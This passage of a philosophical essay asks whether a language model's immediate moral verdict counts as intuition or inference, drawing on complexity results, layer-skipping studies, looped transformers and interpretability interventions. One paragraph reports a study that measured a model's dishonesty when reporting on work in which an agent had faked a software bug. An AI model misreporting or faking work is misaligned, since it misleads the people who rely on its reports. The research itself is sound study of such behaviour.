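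A separate personal level would have to be independent enough for us to study it while largely ignoring what goes on below it, and Rupert finds nothing in cognitive science that supports such a division. Cognitive scientists try to explain measurements of behaviour, such as response times in experiments, and their best explanations often combine different kinds of cause. For example, a conscious memory and an unconscious process might both influence someone's response, and scientists can explain their effects without putting the two on different levels.

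A defender of personal explanations could say that psychologists want to explain the abilities of whole people, such as seeing. Rupert replies that talk of abilities may help scientists think of experiments or summarise results, but they judge a theory by how well it fits the data. They wouldn't accept a worse fit in order to better explain an ability that common sense says we have.

Rupert expects that the best explanations of behaviour may well mention beliefs, desires and conscious states, but he rejects the habit of dismissing evidence because it concerns the "subpersonal level". If he is right, we can't dismiss the layered-computation argument just because the layers are subpersonal. We can still ask Stich's and Lyons's questions about how widely a mind can use a piece of information and how it responds to conflict, because answering them doesn't require dividing the mind into levels.

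### A dilemma for the layered-computation argument

Whether or not a model has a personal level, its number of layers doesn't show that it inferred its verdict on Tom in the sense that matters to intuitionists. If it has a personal level, the layers lie below that level and don't by themselves make the verdict an inference. If it has none, the verdict is non-inferential only in the way a thermostat reading is.

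A thermostat has no beliefs, so its reading isn't based on other beliefs and can't be a justified belief either. The reading may be accurate, and a person may learn the temperature from it, but the knowledge is hers. If a model also has no beliefs, its "Yes" isn't an intuition. The layered-computation argument would then be right that the "Yes" isn't an intuition but wrong about why, since adding layers of processing to a thermostat wouldn't bring it any closer to inferring something.

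This side of the dilemma depends on what "no personal level" means. If Rupert is right, people don't have a personal level either, but they do have beliefs, and their verdicts are nothing like thermostat readings. The comparison with a thermostat therefore works only if the model has no beliefs. Even then, it may understate what the model can do, because a model can change its answer when it is told that Tom's promise was a joke, whereas a thermostat next to a radiator can't correct for the radiator's heat. Something with Chalmers's quasi-beliefs might therefore have states that support and defeat one another in something like the way beliefs do. We could then ask whether its verdict rested on its other quasi-beliefs, much as we do with people.

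The other side of the dilemma is that the model does have beliefs. Most of what happens in the layers is then probably subpersonal, like the processing in a visual system, and the number of steps in that processing doesn't make the verdict an inference. But some of what happens in the layers may not be subpersonal. If beliefs are computational states, as many philosophers think, some of the model's beliefs might be patterns of activity in the middle of the network.

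For example, a belief that Tom broke a promise might form there and combine with a standing belief that breaking promises is wrong. Regardless of the number of layers involved, the verdict would be inferential if its justification depended on those two beliefs, but it could be non-inferential if the network responded directly to what Tom did.

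## Whether layers are steps of reasoning

A model with 80 layers might have room for an argument with 80 steps. One layer could represent that Tom made a promise, the next that he broke it, and another that liking a book is no excuse. Mathematicians can partly work out how much step-by-step computation fits into one forward pass, but only experiments can show whether trained models use their layers this way.

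### What fits into one forward pass

Some problems seem to require one step after another. Suppose five cups stand in the order A B C D E, and someone gives these instructions:

1. Swap the first two cups. (B A C D E)
2. Swap the second and third. (B C A D E)
3. Move the last cup to the front. (E B C A D)
4. Swap the first and last. (D B C A E)

Someone who follows the instructions in order takes four steps to find that D is now first, and would take a thousand steps for a thousand instructions. Two people can find the answer in two rounds. In the first round, one person works out what the first two instructions do together (the first cup goes to third place and the next two move up), while the other works out what the last two do together (the fourth cup goes to the front and the first three move back). In the second round, they combine their results. A large enough team could handle a thousand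 instructions in ten rounds, but the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long the prompt. The layers run one after another, and each processes all the tokens at once. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that such a network, working with limited numerical precision, can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve for inputs of any length, if the number of gates doesn't grow too fast as the input gets longer. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which checks whether more than half of its inputs are on. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to transformers that calculate with far more precision than any practical one.

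Most complexity theorists believe that no TC⁰ circuits can solve the cups problem for lists of every length. If they are right, a transformer that has to answer immediately can't either.

Written reasoning removes this limit. The model can write down the new order of the cups after each instruction, so the next pass has only one more to follow. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer can imitate a circuit of any depth by writing down the value of one gate at a time. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the model gains little if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but can solve problems like the one about the cups if the number grows in proportion to the length. With a polynomial number of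 steps, slightly idealised transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the cups problem, using rearrangements of five numbers. Without written steps, the networks were right about 20 per cent of the time in most cases, no better than guessing among five options. Networks that learned to write out each intermediate order did well, even with few layers. A third group also learned to predict the intermediate orders, but couldn't write them down and read them back before answering, and didn't do well. So the benefit came from using the written steps, not just from the extra information in training.

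### How far a fixed number of layers goes

The limit concerns lists of unlimited length, and Tom's story is short. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculate how many layers are enough for a list of a given length. For problems like the one about the cups, a transformer can handle *n* instructions if it has

4 × log₂ *n* + 5

layers, with the logarithm rounded up. So 29 layers are enough for 64 instructions, and 77 layers are enough for 262,144. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. But when Merrill and Sabharwal trained networks on a similar task, they found that the length a network could handle did grow with its depth in roughly this way. Each doubling of the length required about 4.8 more layers.

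An 80-layer model therefore has more than enough layers to carry out a short moral argument, but this doesn't show that it does so. A network can take many steps to keep track of cups without treating anything as a reason, and a person can infer from two premises, in a single step, that Tom acted wrongly. The formal limits on a forward pass neither require nor prevent such an inference.

### Which limits depend on unproved assumptions

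The results about what written reasoning can do are theorems about idealised transformers. Many of the limits on a single pass also depend on conjectures. To show that a single pass can't solve the cups problem, Li and colleagues assume that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class of problems for circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Other limits, such as the one on solving systems of linear equations, depend on the assumption that TC⁰ doesn't contain every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

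Li and colleagues prove one limit without such an assumption. A transformer that has a fixed depth and rounds every number to a fixed number of digits can't determine whether an arbitrarily long string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Rounding also complicates the other results. Real computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total, and Li and colleagues leave open whether the TC⁰ limit covers all transformers that calculate this way.

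AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory in 2026, but apparently not these. Lance Fortnow's *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists results that OpenAI released in October, including a proof that randomness adds nothing to computation with very little memory. That proof doesn't separate TC⁰ from the larger classes. In November, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. But *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the proof concerns circuits that add and multiply, which may be weaker than circuits of logic gates, and that it gives no technique for separating the traditional classes.

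Experts disagree about how soon such a technique will come. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow doesn't expect to live to see a proof that P ≠ NP. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson feels that one is not far off, because he has just seen AI prove limits on computation that he had expected to be almost as hard to prove. (A proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't automatically separate TC⁰ from NC¹.) Aaronson also remembers colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2. It turned out to be 9/4, so it seems wise not to treat a popular conjecture as a theorem. Whether these conjectures are true hardly matters for Tom's case, since we still wouldn't know what a model does with a fifty-word story even if they were all false.

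### How trained models use their layers

A transformer's layer doesn't replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it:

new vector = old vector + attention's contribution + the small network's contribution.

Researchers can therefore measure how much each layer adds, or skip a layer and see what changes. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) does both, mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta. Most of its measurements use ten maths word problems.

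The contributions became much smaller relative to the vector around the middle of the network. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on them, although it still affected the token the model was about to produce. Csordás and colleagues then skipped layers for the earlier tokens only, and looked at the effect on the tokens after them. Skipping layers in the second half made almost no difference, except for a few at the very top, so the second half doesn't seem to have been producing intermediate results for later use.

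They also converted the vector at each layer directly into a prediction of the next token. From about the middle layer onwards, these predictions got closer and closer to the final one. So this model's later layers seem mostly to refine an answer by adjusting the probabilities, rather than build new results from earlier ones. If a model treated Tom's case in the same way, the last 40 of its 80 layers might do little more than make "Yes" somewhat more or less probable.

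The first half of the layers could still carry out a chain of steps. If it did, we would expect harder problems to make more use of later layers, since each layer can only use results from earlier ones. Csordás and colleagues tested this with maths problems of different difficulty and with questions that require different numbers of factual steps, using 20 examples at each level. They found no sign that the harder problems used more depth.

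Csordás and colleagues review earlier studies that support the same conclusion. Lad and colleagues found that, apart from the first and last layers, models still perform well if you skip a layer or swap two neighbouring ones. Gromov and colleagues removed half of a network's layers without much effect on its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. You can't usually swap two steps of a proof when the second depends on the first, so many of these layers probably aren't steps of that kind.

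Maths is an exception. Removing or rearranging layers does much more damage there, as you would expect if the model were combining intermediate results. Other researchers have found mechanisms that span several layers, including some for two-step factual recall. The tests by Csordás and colleagues use few examples and broad measures, and could miss a short chain of steps in only a few layers. The models they tested are also old, and the strongest models of late 2026 may not use their layers in the same way. The experiments do show that you can't tell how many steps of reasoning a model went through by counting its layers.

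### The same answers from a different machine

Another argument against counting layers is that different machines can give the same answers. A model accepts prompts only up to some maximum length, so there are finitely many possible prompts. In principle, someone could record the model's response to each one in a table. A network with few layers but an enormous number of units could store the same table.

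Suppose, then, that a deep network and a shallow one agree about Tom and about everything else. If the number of layers determined whether a verdict was inferred, the deep network's "Yes" would be a conclusion and the shallow one's might be an intuition. It seems strange for the status of a moral verdict to depend on a difference that no conversation could ever reveal.

The shallow machine would be impractical, but the argument requires only that such machines be possible. For prompts of just 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the table would need 10²⁵⁰ entries. Replacing depth with width can require a very large network even when no table is stored. By the curves that Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their experimental results, a 6-layer network could track about 23 rearrangements at a width of 512 and about 30 at a width of 1,024, while a 24-layer network of width 512 could track about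 310. If the curves held far beyond the tested range, a 6-layer network would have to be hundreds of trillions of units wide to match the 24-layer one.

A defender of the layered-computation argument can reply that inference concerns how someone reaches an answer, not just which answer she gives. If one student proves a theorem and another recalls it from memory, they can write the same result in an exam, but only the first inferred it. Ned Block's thought experiment, which Millière and Buckner discuss, makes a similar point about intelligence. As a counterexample to the Turing test, which judges a machine only by its conversation, Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a giant database of possible exchanges.

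I think this reply is right, and it also limits what we can learn from the conflict test suggested by Lyons's work. The table would contain an entry for the prompt where the user adds that Tom made his promise under threat, and the output listed there might be a retraction of the verdict. The machine would appear to give up a belief because of a conflict, but it would only be looking up another row. We need to know something about the mechanism before we can treat the changed answer as evidence that the machine has a belief.

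But the reply doesn't show that layers are steps of reasoning. The two students differ because one relied on premises and the other on memory, not because one went through more stages. A network with more layers could rely on the same intermediate information, in the same order, as a network with fewer layers, but take smaller steps. Csordás and colleagues found something like this when they trained linear maps to predict the activity in a large Qwen 2.5 model from the activity in a smaller one with fewer layers. The layers that matched best were at the same relative depth, as if the larger model had spread the same computation over more layers. It would be odd to say that the larger model had reasoned more as a result.

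So one verdict can be inferential and an identical one non-inferential, if only the first depends on a belief about promises as a premise. The table's "Yes" doesn't depend on any such belief, but like a thermostat's reading, it isn't an intuition.

### Stages in human vision

A person can recognise a dog in a photograph shown for a small fraction of a second, and her visual system does this in stages. Signals from her retinas reach the primary visual cortex, where many cells respond to edges at particular angles, then continue through further areas, where cells respond to more complex shapes and eventually to whole objects. She doesn't normally have beliefs about the edges, and she could be justified in believing she saw a dog without being able to say anything about them.

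These stages resemble a network's layers in one important way, which is that later ones use what earlier ones produce. If the stages don't make the perception of a dog a conclusion from premises about edges, then layers alone don't make a model's verdict a conclusion from premises about promises. A transformer may have many more layers than the visual system has stages, but it is hard to see why adding layers would turn the process into inference. Kiefer would reject the comparison because of the content of the states and how they fit together, not because of the number of stages.

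The comparison can't show that a model *sees* that Tom acted wrongly. When we see a dog, the dog is in view, and vision has a long record of identifying dogs correctly, but it is controversial whether anyone perceives wrongness at all. The comparison also doesn't show that a model responds to broken promises as directly as an image classifier applies the label "dog". The model might instead apply a general principle, which could take the same number of layers as responding directly.

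The brain also has many connections from later visual areas back to earlier ones, and it can keep working on an unclear image for longer. An ordinary transformer can't do this within a forward pass, though some newer designs can.

### Models that loop before answering

A looped transformer passes information through the same block of layers repeatedly before producing a token. Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a language model of this kind in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). It performed much better on reasoning tasks with more computation, without putting the extra work into words. How quickly it settled also varied with context. Geiping and colleagues call the model a proof of concept, but others have continued this line of work, including in *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026).

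*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a design with three parts. The first turns the input into an internal state, the second revises this state as many times as the user chooses, and the third turns the final state into an answer. Extra rounds add no weights or text. Training checks only the final output, so it doesn't directly require the intermediate states to correspond to sentences a person could follow.

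Looping can extend what a transformer can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that a looped transformer can determine whether a route connects two points in a network if the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of points. It first records which points are directly connected. In each round, if it has recorded connections from A to B and from B to C, it records one from A to C. This doubles the length of the routes it can find, so ten rounds cover routes of up to 1,024 links. If the points are claims and the links are "if this, then that", the same procedure follows a long chain of implications without writing any of them out as text.

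These models make it hard to treat an immediate answer as a sign of intuition. A user can, to some extent, rule out long chains of reasoning in an ordinary transformer by making it answer without written steps, but a looped model given the same request might answer "Yes" after hundreds of rounds of unwritten computation. A person who works through an argument in her head has still made an inference, and we shouldn't judge a model differently just because it didn't write its argument down. Looping also removes one of Kiefer's reasons for doubting that a single pass is an inference, because the output of the later layers can influence the earlier ones on the next round.

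Yet a long computation needn't be an argument. On Audi's view, thinking briefly about his claim about the grandmother helps people understand it better but doesn't supply premises for it. Similarly, a looped model might use its rounds to work out what happened in Tom's story, or to settle on an answer it had nearly reached at the start. Its verdict could then be non-inferential however long it took.

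It is also uncertain how much models will use the extra rounds. Csordás and colleagues point out that looping won't fix ordinary models' failure to use more depth on harder problems if the cause is what they learn in pretraining, though it might if the cause is the architecture. Their small experiment had mixed results. They compared ordinary transformers with MoEUT, a design that reuses its layers, on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training. When the networks learned to predict only the answers, MoEUT got 63 per cent right and the ordinary transformer 48. When they learned to predict the questions as well, as language models usually do, MoEUT got 36 per cent and the ordinary transformer 41.

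To find out whether a looped model inferred its verdict on Tom, researchers would have to look at what its state represents after each round. Suppose the state first represented that Tom had promised to return the book, and some rounds later that he therefore owed it to his friend. If changing the first representation also changed the second and the verdict, that would be some evidence that the model had inferred its verdict. If the state only moved steadily towards "Yes", we would know from the number of rounds how long the model took, but not whether it had reasoned.

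## Intermediate conclusions inside a single forward pass

If you ask people for the capital of the state containing Dallas, most will think of Texas and then of Austin. A language model can answer "Austin" without writing out any reasoning. It may have identified the state first, or it may have seen "Dallas" and "Austin" together so often in training that it didn't need to. Researchers can't tell which happened from the number of layers, but they can look for a representation of Texas inside the network and see what the model answers when they change it.

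### How interventions work

The simplest way to study an intermediate representation is to decode it. For example, researchers record a model's activity on many sentences and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from that activity alone whether each sentence's subject is singular or plural. If the probe works on new sentences, the activity carries information about grammatical number, but the model may not use that information.

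In an *intervention*, researchers change the activity and observe what happens to the output. Millière and Buckner describe a study in which Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model's activity, which made the model worse at matching verbs to subjects. Interventions can also help explain mistakes. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and the probe reads "plural" from its activity. If shifting only that part of the activity to "singular" corrects the verb, the model probably made the mistake because it had misrepresented the subject.

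Researchers can remove a pattern, which they call ablation, or add more of it, which they call steering:

new activation = old activation + α × direction of the pattern,

where α sets the strength of the push. They can also swap two patterns. If an activation has 5 units of "Texas" and none of "California", it has none of "Texas" and 5 of "California" after the swap, and everything else stays the same. A successful swap tells us more than a successful ablation. Damage to a network can spoil an answer for many reasons, but few of them would produce the particular wrong answer that the new pattern implies.

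### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model's neurons are hard to interpret because each one typically responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore built a "replacement model", described in detail in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces the small networks inside the layers with 30 million new units called features. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. By tracing which features strengthen which others, the researchers can draw a graph of how the model may have reached an answer.

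Researchers gave Claude the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph describes the replacement model, so this was only a hypothesis about Claude, and the researchers tested it by intervening on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named the capital of another state. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

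They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features that they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model output "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin couldn't have produced that answer, so the model must have a step that goes from whichever state it is representing to that state's capital.

The model also had a shortcut to "Austin" that ran alongside the two steps. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes like this in almost every prompt they studied. When they asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays, one route led from Jordan to basketball, while another led from the word "sport" to sports in general. So there may be no simple answer to whether a model inferred an answer or recalled it. People can also believe something for two reasons at once, and may keep believing it after losing one.

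The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published cases are the successes. The replacement model is an approximation, and it copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. The interventions also hold some activity at fixed values, which guarantees that certain effects inside the network match the graph, so the researchers put most weight on changes in the model's answers.

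Later work at Anthropic repeated the swap on newer models and more questions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* finds, for each token in a model's vocabulary, a direction that tends to make the model produce that token, now or later. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the expected answer in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

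Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the numbers directly, so the model seems to have used the animal before it had worked out the number. If the direction for "spider" already contained a bit of "8", the animal swap might have inserted the new answer directly, but then both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. The researchers also followed a longer chain in Opus 4.5, which had to complete "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =". The number 21 came to the top first, then 42, then the answer, 49.

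A failed swap doesn't show that the model skipped the intermediate step. The method finds directions only for concepts that a single token can name, and a model may also represent Texas or a spider in some other way.

### Composed answers and memorised ones

A correct answer to a two-step question is weak evidence that a model took both steps unless researchers can rule out a shortcut. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, use the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model trained on text where her name often appears near "United States" could answer correctly without having learned when she was born. They therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

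Models can also fail even when they have learned both facts. Lindsey and colleagues summarise earlier research on one reason for this, including *Hopping Too Late* (2024). The model may complete the first step so deep in the network that the remaining layers cannot perform the second, even though earlier layers could. One proposed remedy is to give the earlier layers access to the later layers' results.

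Another way to rule out shortcuts is to teach a model invented facts, which it can't have seen combined. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) did this with Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models could combine two invented facts when they wrote out their reasoning, but not when they had to answer immediately. The first version of the paper called this the "two-hop curse". The revised version reports that the models could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was something they already knew. For example, a model taught that a fictional woman was born in Peru might be able to name the capital of her birth country. So the failure is narrower than the original name suggested, and it may have more to do with how models store newly taught facts than with an inability to take two steps.

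More recent models do much better on facts they learned during ordinary training. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). The questions combined facts that rarely occur together, and always guessing the most common answer would have scored less than 5 per cent. GPT-4 answered 9.7 per cent of the two-step questions and 3.9 per cent of the three-step questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 scored 31 and 7 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 60 and 34 per cent. With four steps, every model was at or near chance. Developers have released stronger models since, so these figures probably understate what models can do now.

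The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro came from prompts that listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. The numbers contain no information about the question, but they give the network more positions at which to compute. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell to 46 and 18 per cent. Greenblatt also warns that Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so there is a small chance that it sometimes used hidden reasoning. The models did better when they only had to look up several facts and add them together, which suggests that the main difficulty is having to finish one step before starting the next.

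This ability seems to develop late in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, and put all the facts in the prompt. Three sentences gave birth years, three said who was born in the same year as whom, and the seventh was a question about someone's birth year. Guessing would get a third of the answers right. The best models reached about 50 per cent, and most of this advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added to the prompt.

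Even when a question is new, a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) points out that a model might take the steps one at a time, or might have stored the combined relation, so that it goes from a city to the capital of its state without representing the state. Researchers therefore look for the unstated middle term inside the network. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that in one trained model the middle term was already prominent by layer 5, which marked the transition between the two steps. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports that a very small set of attention heads in Gemma 2 27B identified an unstated country when the model went from a city to a capital.

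A model that can take two steps won't necessarily take them when a shortcut is available. Human writing is full of broken promises and people complaining about them, so a model could easily have learned to go straight from stories like Tom's to disapproval, even if it could also have applied a principle about promises.

### General rules

A general rule works whatever the subject matter, whereas knowing that Austin is the capital of Texas doesn't help anyone find the capital of Peru. Millière and Buckner report that Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on short programs, roughly of the form "a = 5, b = a, c = b", and asked it for the value of a variable. Interventions showed that specialised attention heads carried information between positions according to the program's structure, whatever the variables and values were. The network relied on shallow shortcuts early in training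 and developed this general mechanism later.

That network was trained only on such programs. Kim and colleagues (2025), whose work Millière and Buckner also summarise, studied syllogisms in language models trained on ordinary text. They found a circuit that works regardless of subject matter, but the model's knowledge of the world can override it. For example, "all birds can swim" and "sparrows are birds" imply that sparrows can swim. A model with a circuit that favours this conclusion might still reject it because of what the model has learned about sparrows. Similarly, people are more likely to accept a bad argument if they find its conclusion believable. So a model's mistakes in logic don't show that it has no general rule.

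A successful intervention doesn't show that it has one either. Researchers trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on records of moves in the board game Othello, and found that they could read the position of the pieces from its activity. When they flipped a square in this internal board, the network chose moves legal in the altered position. Later studies suggested that the network relied on many local rules of thumb, some of which conflict, although it had seemed to have learned the rules of the game.

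### Whether these steps are inferences

The network's answer about Dallas easily meets Kornblith's standard for reasoning if the pattern for Texas is a representation, since what the pattern stands for determines what happens next. It plausibly meets Buckner's too, because the step from state to capital also works for California. The result is mixed under Shea's distinction. Getting from Texas to Austin requires knowledge specific to Texas, as getting from "dog" to "barks" requires knowledge of dogs, but the network can apply the same step to different states. Variable tracking is a clearer case of a procedure that doesn't depend on content.

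A bare inferential transition is harder to show, because it requires sentence-like representations and a logical rule. Millière and Buckner leave open whether even variable tracking qualifies. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that its method treats the model's active concepts as an unstructured collection. The method can reveal that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are active, but not how the model combines them, if it does. "Tom broke his promise to Ann" and "Ann broke her promise to Tom" contain nearly the same concepts, so a list of active concepts wouldn't be enough to identify the thought.

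Some accounts also require the premises to be beliefs. Stich's test for belief was whether a mind can use a piece of information for many purposes, and the same researchers ran a similar test. They swapped the model's concept of "France" for "China" on prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model answered all of them as if they were about China. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly active.

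In another of their experiments, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. When asked, it said the passage was in French, and for a famous author in that language it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. So the model can hold information in one form that it can report and reason with, and use the same information in another form for a routine task. Stich raised the same worry about the linguist and her rule of grammar.

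So some immediate answers are inferred, at least on accounts that don't require a thinker to see the premises as supporting the conclusion or to have sentence-like thoughts. We can't assume that a moral verdict is non-inferential just because the model gave it without written reasoning.

### What researchers have found behind moral verdicts

Research on how models make moral judgements is less advanced than research on how they identify state capitals. Much of the moral research shows that models represent moral matters, or that altering these representations changes what models say. Neither finding explains how a model normally reaches a verdict.

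Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, observed one model on 54 moral prompts without intervening. They used automatically generated descriptions of what each neuron responds to, and about 5 per cent of the neurons they recorded had descriptions related to ethics. The most active of these typically ranked third in activity on trolley problems and ninth on other dilemmas. They stress that the small share doesn't mean a small role, because neurons without an ethical label might also contribute to moral processing, and that a high rank doesn't show that a neuron influenced the verdict.

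Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, combined decoding with steering in 14 models. They looked for directions corresponding to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, which one psychological theory treats as the foundations of morality. They found such directions even in models that had only been pretrained, although some of the directions separated moral from non-moral Reddit posts only modestly. Steering a model along a direction changed its answers to a questionnaire about that foundation, and in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation the change was roughly proportional to the strength of the steering.

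That effect is causal, but it shows only that the direction *can* change the answers. Making someone angry could lead her to condemn Tom, but it wouldn't follow that her usual verdicts come from anger. To find out what a verdict normally depends on, researchers have to remove or replace something that is already active when the model reaches that verdict.

One study that did this found little effect. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) describes a two-layer transformer trained on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. The researchers identified 45 of 256 neurons that seemed to compute which group of people mattered more. Removing them reduced the model's agreement with the labels only from 92.1 to 90.8 per cent.

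*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) is the work closest to Tom's case. It compared two ways of asking whether an act was acceptable. One cited a social rule, and the other mentioned the effects on those involved. In three models, one direction tracked which version the question used, and another tracked whether the act was acceptable. Steering along the first direction changed the verdicts considerably, by more than twice as much as steering along either of two random directions.

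But the direction may reflect the wording of the question more than any style of moral reasoning. On 32 newly written questions, a probe for this difference was right 59 per cent of the time, and a simple keyword search 75 per cent. So Shi claims only that the models distinguish two ways of being asked. The rule-based questions also stated a rule. Someone who asks about Tom doesn't mention any rule about promises, so we would need to know whether the model supplies one itself.

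The clearest evidence that moral concepts affect a model's behaviour comes from a training experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them, then tested it on other tasks without interruptions. In one test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had faked a software bug. Its average dishonesty, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 after it. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 words such as "ethical" and "truth" from the trained model, the score rose to 0.22. Removing the same directions from the original model made no difference. So representations of ethical concepts can make a model behave better, but they may play no part in similar behaviour by a model with different training.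 The experiment also measured only the model's own honesty and did not test its verdicts on other people's conduct.

### An experiment on Tom's promise

None of these studies tests whether a verdict like the one on Tom passes through "a promise was broken" and "breaking promises is wrong". Researchers could test this with methods like those used for Dallas.

Researchers would first need to find a pattern for "a promise was broken" that appears in many different stories, including ones that never use the word "promise". The pattern should be absent when a story says that a promise was *not* broken. The second requirement is demanding. Millière and Buckner report that probes trained to detect whether a model represents a statement as true did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements.

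If replacing this pattern with one for a kept promise changed the verdict to "No", that wouldn't yet be bad news for intuitionists. Anyone who finds Tom's act wrong has to understand what he did, and an intuition about a case can depend on its details. The general principle matters more. Researchers would have to find a pattern for "breaking promises is wrong" that is active while the model reads the story. If the principle is stored only in the weights, they would have to edit those instead. They could then compare these predictions:

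| Change inside the model | If the principle is a premise | If the model responds directly to the broken promise |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Yes, that was wrong" | "Yes, that was wrong" |
| The broken promise becomes a kept one | "No" | "No" |
| The principle is weakened | "Yes" becomes much less likely | "Yes" stays about as likely |
| A new principle replaces it, on which people may break promises they regret | The verdict depends on whether Tom regretted promising | The verdict ignores his regret |

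A premise about promises should matter only when there is a promise for it to apply to, and the broken promise should matter only when the principle is in place. Let L be the logarithm of the odds of "Yes" against "No". Researchers could measure how much the broken promise raises L with the principle intact, and subtract how much it raises L with the principle weakened:

interaction = [L(broken, intact) − L(kept, intact)] − [L(broken, weakened) − L(kept, weakened)].

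Suppose L is 4 for a broken promise and −2 for a kept one when the principle is intact, a difference of 6. If both are −2 once the principle is weakened, the interaction is 6, and the whole effect of the broken promise depends on the principle. If they remain at 4 and −2, the interaction is 0, and the model responds directly. If the model uses both routes, as it did for Dallas, the interaction should be between 0 and 6.

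The experiment would need several controls. Tom kept something that belonged to someone else, so a model might condemn him for what amounts to theft. Researchers should therefore include stories in which the only fault is a broken promise, such as a promise to phone a friend. A pattern for "breaking promises is wrong" might also partly represent "wrong" in general, and removing it could make the model more lenient about everything. To rule this out, researchers should check that verdicts on cruelty stay the same. In some trials, they should ask whether Tom acted acceptably, so that condemning him requires the answer "No".

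A rougher test would remove all the most active concepts at once. When researchers did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but it could still classify the sentiment of a text and say whether a sentence was acceptable English. None of their fourteen tasks focused on moral verdicts. If the model still reached the same verdict on Tom, that would suggest the verdict is a routine classification, like noticing that a sentence is ungrammatical. It wouldn't prove that the verdict was non-inferential, since a rule could operate through concepts that the method misses.

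### Causes and evidence

If the experiment shows that the verdict depends on the principle, then the principle is one of the verdict's causes, but it may not be the model's evidence for the verdict. If an experimenter could reverse your visual system's assumption that light comes from above, different shapes would look hollow to you, but you don't reason from that assumption. Like the hiker's belief about snakes, a principle about promises might only make a model more sensitive to the details of the case it is judging.

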